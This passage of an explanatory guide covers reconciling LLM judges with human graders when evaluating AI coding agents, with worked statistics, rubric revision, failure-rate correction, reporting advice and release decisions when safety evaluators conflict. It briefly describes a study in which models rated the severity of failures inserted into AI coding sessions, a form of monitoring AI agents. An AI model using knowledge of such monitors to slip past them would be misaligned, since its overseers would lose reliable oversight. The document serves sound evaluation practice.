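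The company should first open a few of the judge's prompts and check whether anything is missing, because this part of the fourth test takes only minutes. *Enforcing Input Assurance for LLM-Based Evaluation Pipelines* (AI in Testing Daily, 2026) reports that the software that prepares transcripts for LLM judges routinely drops the structured records of what an agent did, so the judge grades blank steps.

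Google published a shorter list in October 2026. It recommends repeated grading, chance-corrected comparison with human experts, and several judges (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*). Google treats large swings between repeated grades as a sign of an ambiguous rubric, but random sampling can also cause them, so someone still has to read the items. Google also suggests that consensus between models can reveal a deteriorating judge without immediate human review, but this works only if the models don't make the same errors.

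### Two agents and two winners

Suppose agents A and B each try to fix the same 100 bugs. The LLM judge accepts 82 of A's patches and 76 of B's, while the maintainer accepts 66 of A's and 75 of B's. The two graders disagree on 31 of the 200 patches and on which agent is better.

The company has the judge grade everything twice more. About 6 of the 200 verdicts change between any two runs, and taking the majority verdict of the three runs settles 2 of the disputes. Rewording the prompt changes 7 verdicts, hardly more than rerunning the same prompt does. Noise and wording therefore can't explain most of the 29 remaining disputes.

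Two other maintainers read those 29 patches, mixed with 29 on which the graders agreed, without seeing any earlier verdicts. They disagree on 8 of the disputed patches, and each finds the other's verdict reasonable. All 8 fix only part of the reported problem, and the rubric doesn't cover partial fixes. They agree on the other 21, siding with the first maintainer on 17 and with the judge on 4, which the first maintainer had misread. Both also reject one patch that the original graders had accepted, so the disputed patches don't include all the errors.

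The company then reads the prompts for the 17 patches the judge got wrong. Thirteen of the patches break a house rule that wasn't in the prompt, and the prompts for the other 4 left out the end of the patch. Given the rules and the complete patches, the judge corrects 14 of the 17 verdicts. It also starts rejecting 2 of 50 patches that all the maintainers accept, which the company would have missed if it had retested only the errors.

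Finally, the company adds a line about partial fixes to the rubric and predicts that B will lead on bugs that involve a house rule. It then has the judge and the maintainers grade both agents on 100 new bugs. The table shows how many patches the maintainers accept.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bugs that involve a house rule | 20 | 30 |
| 60 other bugs | 48 | 46 |
| Total | 68 | 76 |

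The judge accepts 71 of A's patches and 77 of B's, so B now leads on the judge's grades too. On the house-rule bugs, the maintainers accept only B's patch in 13 cases and only A's in 3. B leads by 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 43, so the prediction holds. On all 100 bugs, they accept only B's patch in 19 cases and only A's in 11, a lead of 8 points with a 95% interval from about −3 to 19. The company can say that B follows house rules better, but it hasn't established that B is better overall.

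### Rewriting the rubric

Rewriting the grading instructions is the right remedy when competent people disagree about the same kind of item. The company has to test the new wording on fresh items, because it wrote the line about partial fixes with those 8 patches in mind.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, recommends in *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators who adjust any part of their procedure explore on a handful of items, tune on 70 to 80% of the items, and report results only from the remaining 20 to 30%. It also recommends recording each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a small team may need more fresh items than they provide. For example, if two graders agree on 18 of 20 test items, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 68 to 99%.

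Netflix has described how it controls such changes for a judge that checks AI-written explanations of its recommendations. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a model rewrites the rubric when the judge makes a mistake, but a person has to approve the new version, and the team can quickly restore the old one. Another model compares the judge's reasons with those human graders wrote, since a judge can reject a bad explanation for the wrong reason. People also regrade about 300 explanations a week, and the team retunes the judge if its verdicts have drifted. If people disagree with 5% of 300 verdicts, the 95% interval runs from about 2.5 to 7.5%, so one week's sample could reveal a large drift but not a small one. Netflix published no figures on how well the procedure works.

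The main danger is that a team will rewrite the rubric until its graders agree. The easiest way to raise agreement is to stop asking about whatever the graders find hard. Suppose 20 of 200 patches break a house rule, and most of the disputes are about those 20. If the company replaces "an acceptable fix" with "the export finishes without an error", agreement might rise from 85% to 98%. Both graders would then correctly pass all 20 patches under the new rubric. The company would have a reliable measure of something its tests already check, and the higher agreement would look like progress. The same can happen gradually if the company makes many small edits and keeps each one that raises agreement.

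Choosing an automatic grader creates a similar pressure. The International Network warns that this choice favours properties a machine can score easily over the property the team actually wants to measure.

To guard against this, before it edits anything, the company can pick a set of patches that represent the hard part of the construct and have maintainers settle the label for each one. Every later version of the rubric has to reproduce those labels. MagicSchool used its set of severe failures in a similar way when it softened its rubrics. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* reports that 8 of the 21 judges got better at detecting those failures. A set of severe failures protects only the blatant part of the construct, so the company should include patches that competent people could easily miss, like the one with the blank address line.

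### Retraining or replacing a grader

If experts agree with each other but one grader repeatedly disagrees with them, the problem is probably the grader rather than the rubric. The team can have a human grader practise on items with settled verdicts, or add worked examples to an LLM judge's prompt. In both cases, it helps to include the reasons for the verdicts. Google's guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, from Chrome for Developers, gives a written rationale with each human label. In one example, the slogan "Experiencing the prehistoric era" fails because it is too formal for a brand aimed at children of 5 to 10. Without the rationale, it would be unclear whether the tone or the theme was wrong.

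Trained graders may also pick up their trainer's mistakes. Shared mistakes raise their agreement just as a better understanding of the rubric would, so the company should compare their grades with those of a competent maintainer who took no part in the training.

A judge that still makes errors with the right rubric and evidence may need replacing, although a smaller fix sometimes works. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested nine ways of reducing bias on five judges. One of them raised agreement by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for Gemini Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and could have been due to chance. The best set-up for Flash reached 71.0% agreement, while Claude reached 69.5% with the same strategy at about 15 times the cost. Flash's lead could easily be due to chance, but it did at least about as well as Claude. Since the same fix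 helped some judges much more than others, a team has to test it on the judge it will use.

A new judge may also score more or less severely than the old one. Apollo Research (2026) inserted failures into AI coding sessions and had models score how serious they were. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give more severe scores than Claude Sonnet and Opus. A team that switched between them without changing its alert threshold would probably get a different number of alerts from the same sessions. After replacing a judge, as after a version update, the company should reset its thresholds and regrade a sample of old patches.

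### Splitting the score or narrowing the claim

When graders validly measure different things, the company can report separate scores, such as one for whether the export finishes and another for whether the patch respects house rules. Google recommends a separate judge for each criterion, partly so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy.

Separate scores are useful only if the judge distinguishes the criteria. The judge may also give an overall verdict that doesn't follow from those criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by measuring how much of a judge's overall verdict the rubric explains. If the criteria explain little, the judge is relying on something the rubric doesn't mention. If the company later needs one ranking, it has to choose weights for the criteria, which can revive the original dispute.

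A more complicated grading pipeline may not improve the grades either. The American research organisation RAND compared ways of grading with five language models and found that a single rubric reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points, more than complicated pipelines did.

A team can narrow its claim without any new grading. Here the evidence supports "agent B follows house rules better on our bugs", which is a narrower claim than "agent B is better". *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on the validity of language model benchmarks, recommends defining the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure and justifying the claim that it measures it. The narrower claim should rest on a prediction made beforehand, as the company's does. But a claim can become too narrow to be useful. If the company needs to know which agent saves its maintainers more time, it can't learn that from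 a result about house rules.

### Correcting a failure rate

Graders with the same rubric and evidence can still report different failure rates because they make mistakes at different rates. Suppose one judge flags 12% of an agent's patches as failures and another flags 20% of the same patches. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good patches that it passes. If t is the true failure rate, the share of patches that the judge flags is

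q = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts real failures and the second counts false alarms. Solving for t gives

t = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

| | Flags | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
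| Judge 1 | 12% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.07 / 0.75 = 9.3% |
| Judge 2 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.07 / 0.77 = 9.1% |

The judges disagreed because they were calibrated differently. Judge 2 flags more patches mainly because it wrongly flags 13% of the good ones, compared with 5% for judge 1. Averaging the two raw rates would have given 16%, far above either corrected figure.

The corrected rates are less certain than their closeness suggests. Suppose the company had 2,000 patches graded and estimated each judge's error rates from 100 known failures and 200 known good patches. The 95% interval would be about ±4 points for judge 1 and ±6 for judge 2. Most of this uncertainty comes from specificity, because most patches are good and a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate applies to all the good ones. If judge 1's specificity were 0.92 instead of 0.95, its corrected rate would be 5.6%. The company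 would therefore reduce the uncertainty more by labelling extra good patches than extra failures.

The approach can work well with suitable labels. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes how researchers at the National University of Singapore applied a related method to AI feedback on student programs. They estimated both error rates for each judge from five human-labelled datasets. The method's largest error was 1.2 percentage points, about half that of the best combination of 14 models' votes.

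The correction is unreliable when a judge barely distinguishes failures from good outputs. With a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.96, the denominator is 0.21, so the correction multiplies any error in the flag rate by almost five. The formula can also give an impossible answer. If judge 1 flagged only 4% of patches, its corrected rate would be −1.3%. This would suggest that the judge raises fewer false alarms on these patches than on the labelled ones, or that the sample was unlucky.

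More seriously, error rates measured on one set of outputs may not apply to another. A new agent might fail in subtler ways. If judge 1 caught only half of that agent's failures instead of 80%, a flag rate of 12% would mean a failure rate of 15.6%, not 9.3%. The error rates also depend on the reference labels, so if the people who made the labels ignored the address rule, the corrected figure won't reflect it either.

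Finally, the formula corrects a total but can't show whether any single patch was judged correctly. About 62% of judge 1's flags are right, but only 41% of judge 2's, which matters if a maintainer has to look at each flagged patch. Teams with many judges and kinds of output can use a fuller statistical model. *Skewed Score*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes one that teams can use to assess the judges and answer the research question at the same time.

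### What to report

Readers need to see how much a conclusion depends on the graders. Beyond the checks on the judge in Norman and colleagues' protocol, a report should include:

- Who graded, with the people's expertise, any ties to the developers, the judge's exact version and prompt, and the evidence each grader had.
- Agreement before adjudication, as a table of counts. Agreement after a discussion can't show how clear the rubric was to begin with.
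- The result under each grader for the same outputs, with its uncertainty.
- The number of unresolved items, and the score if all of them count as passes or all as failures.
- Whether the conclusion survives a change of grader and, if not, which graders support it.

For the last point, the company can leave out each grader in turn and rank the agents again. It should start with judges related to one of the systems, since they may favour that system, as *Play Favorites* (2025) found for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

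The company could report its results in four sentences. Three maintainers and one LLM judge graded patches by two agents for 100 new bugs, and the judge and maintainers agreed on 182 of the 200 patches before any discussion. The maintainers put agent B ahead by 8 patches, and the judge put it ahead by 6. B's lead was clear on bugs that involve a house rule, where the company had predicted it, but chance could explain the overall lead. An earlier version of the judge, which lacked the house rules, had favoured agent A. The fourth sentence is easy to leave out, but a buyer whose own judge lacks the same information needs it.

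### Official guidance

Official advice on running evaluations grew quickly during 2026. In January the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* as a draft for comment. Its three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST has also set out a statistical approach that often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and has illustrated it with results from 22 language models.

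The International Network's July guidance, which builds on the January draft, allows evaluators to vary the prompts for different models when they want each model's best performance, but requires the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model. It also calls for checking LLM judges against human verdicts on a representative sample and for keeping the judges' logs. These rules would prevent many of the conflicts between organisations, or at least make them traceable. The guidance also calls for investigating large discrepancies with other published scores, but it explicitly excludes the interpretation of results, so it has no rule for what to conclude when a conflict remains.

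It also excludes tests of safeguards and of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, where conflicts may matter most for safety. Guidance for other kinds of evaluation is still to come. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft in late November, open for comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI, and uplift studies measure how much an AI system improves people's ability to do a task.

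### When evaluators conflict over a release

Suppose one evaluator reports that a new model can carry out a serious cyberattack, and another finds no sign of this. Reporting both results doesn't settle whether the developer should release the model.

Before testing, the developer should choose who will make that decision. The head of the team that wants to launch is a poor choice, and so is either evaluator, because each has a stake in the answer. The developer should also decide in advance which results would stop a release. The International Network recommends a related practice, preregistration, in which evaluators approve the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start working with the model.

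The argument for acting on the more worrying result is that releasing a dangerous model is worse than delaying a safe one. Suppose the chance that the model is dangerous was 10% before testing, and each evaluator detects a real danger 80% of the time and raises a false alarm on a safe model 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, one alarm and one clean result together raise the chance to about 27%. If releasing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should delay whenever the chance is above about 5%.

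The argument against always following the worst result is that the rule becomes stricter with each added evaluator. With ten evaluators like these, a safe model would receive at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The rule would give the least careful evaluator a veto, and a developer could avoid alarms by commissioning fewer tests. Delay can also do harm, especially if the new model is safer than the one it replaces. Under the same assumptions, one alarm against nine clean results would leave the chance of danger close to zero, but those assumptions rarely hold. If only one of the ten switched off the model's safeguards or gave it internet access, the other nine did not test the same thing, and their clean results are weak evidence that the alarm is false.

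It therefore seems better to respond to the worrying result with a temporary hold than to treat it as final. The hold should have a review date and a specific next step, such as having the second evaluator repeat the first one's test from its logs. The hold ends if the alarm came from a fault in the test. If the second evaluator instead reproduces the dangerous behaviour, the clean result no longer counts against the worrying one.

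The right default depends on how much harm it does to withhold something. Netflix discards a doubtful explanation rather than showing it, and a missing sentence does little harm. Withholding a whole model can do far more, so a developer may prefer to release it with extra safeguards. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time was to treat a model as having passed a danger threshold if tests couldn't rule that out, and it added stricter protections without having established that the model needed them.

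Outsiders can't always examine the procedure that governments and developers agree on. In August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the starting date, according to Wang (2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), so outsiders could not check at that point whether the framework had a rule for conflicting results.
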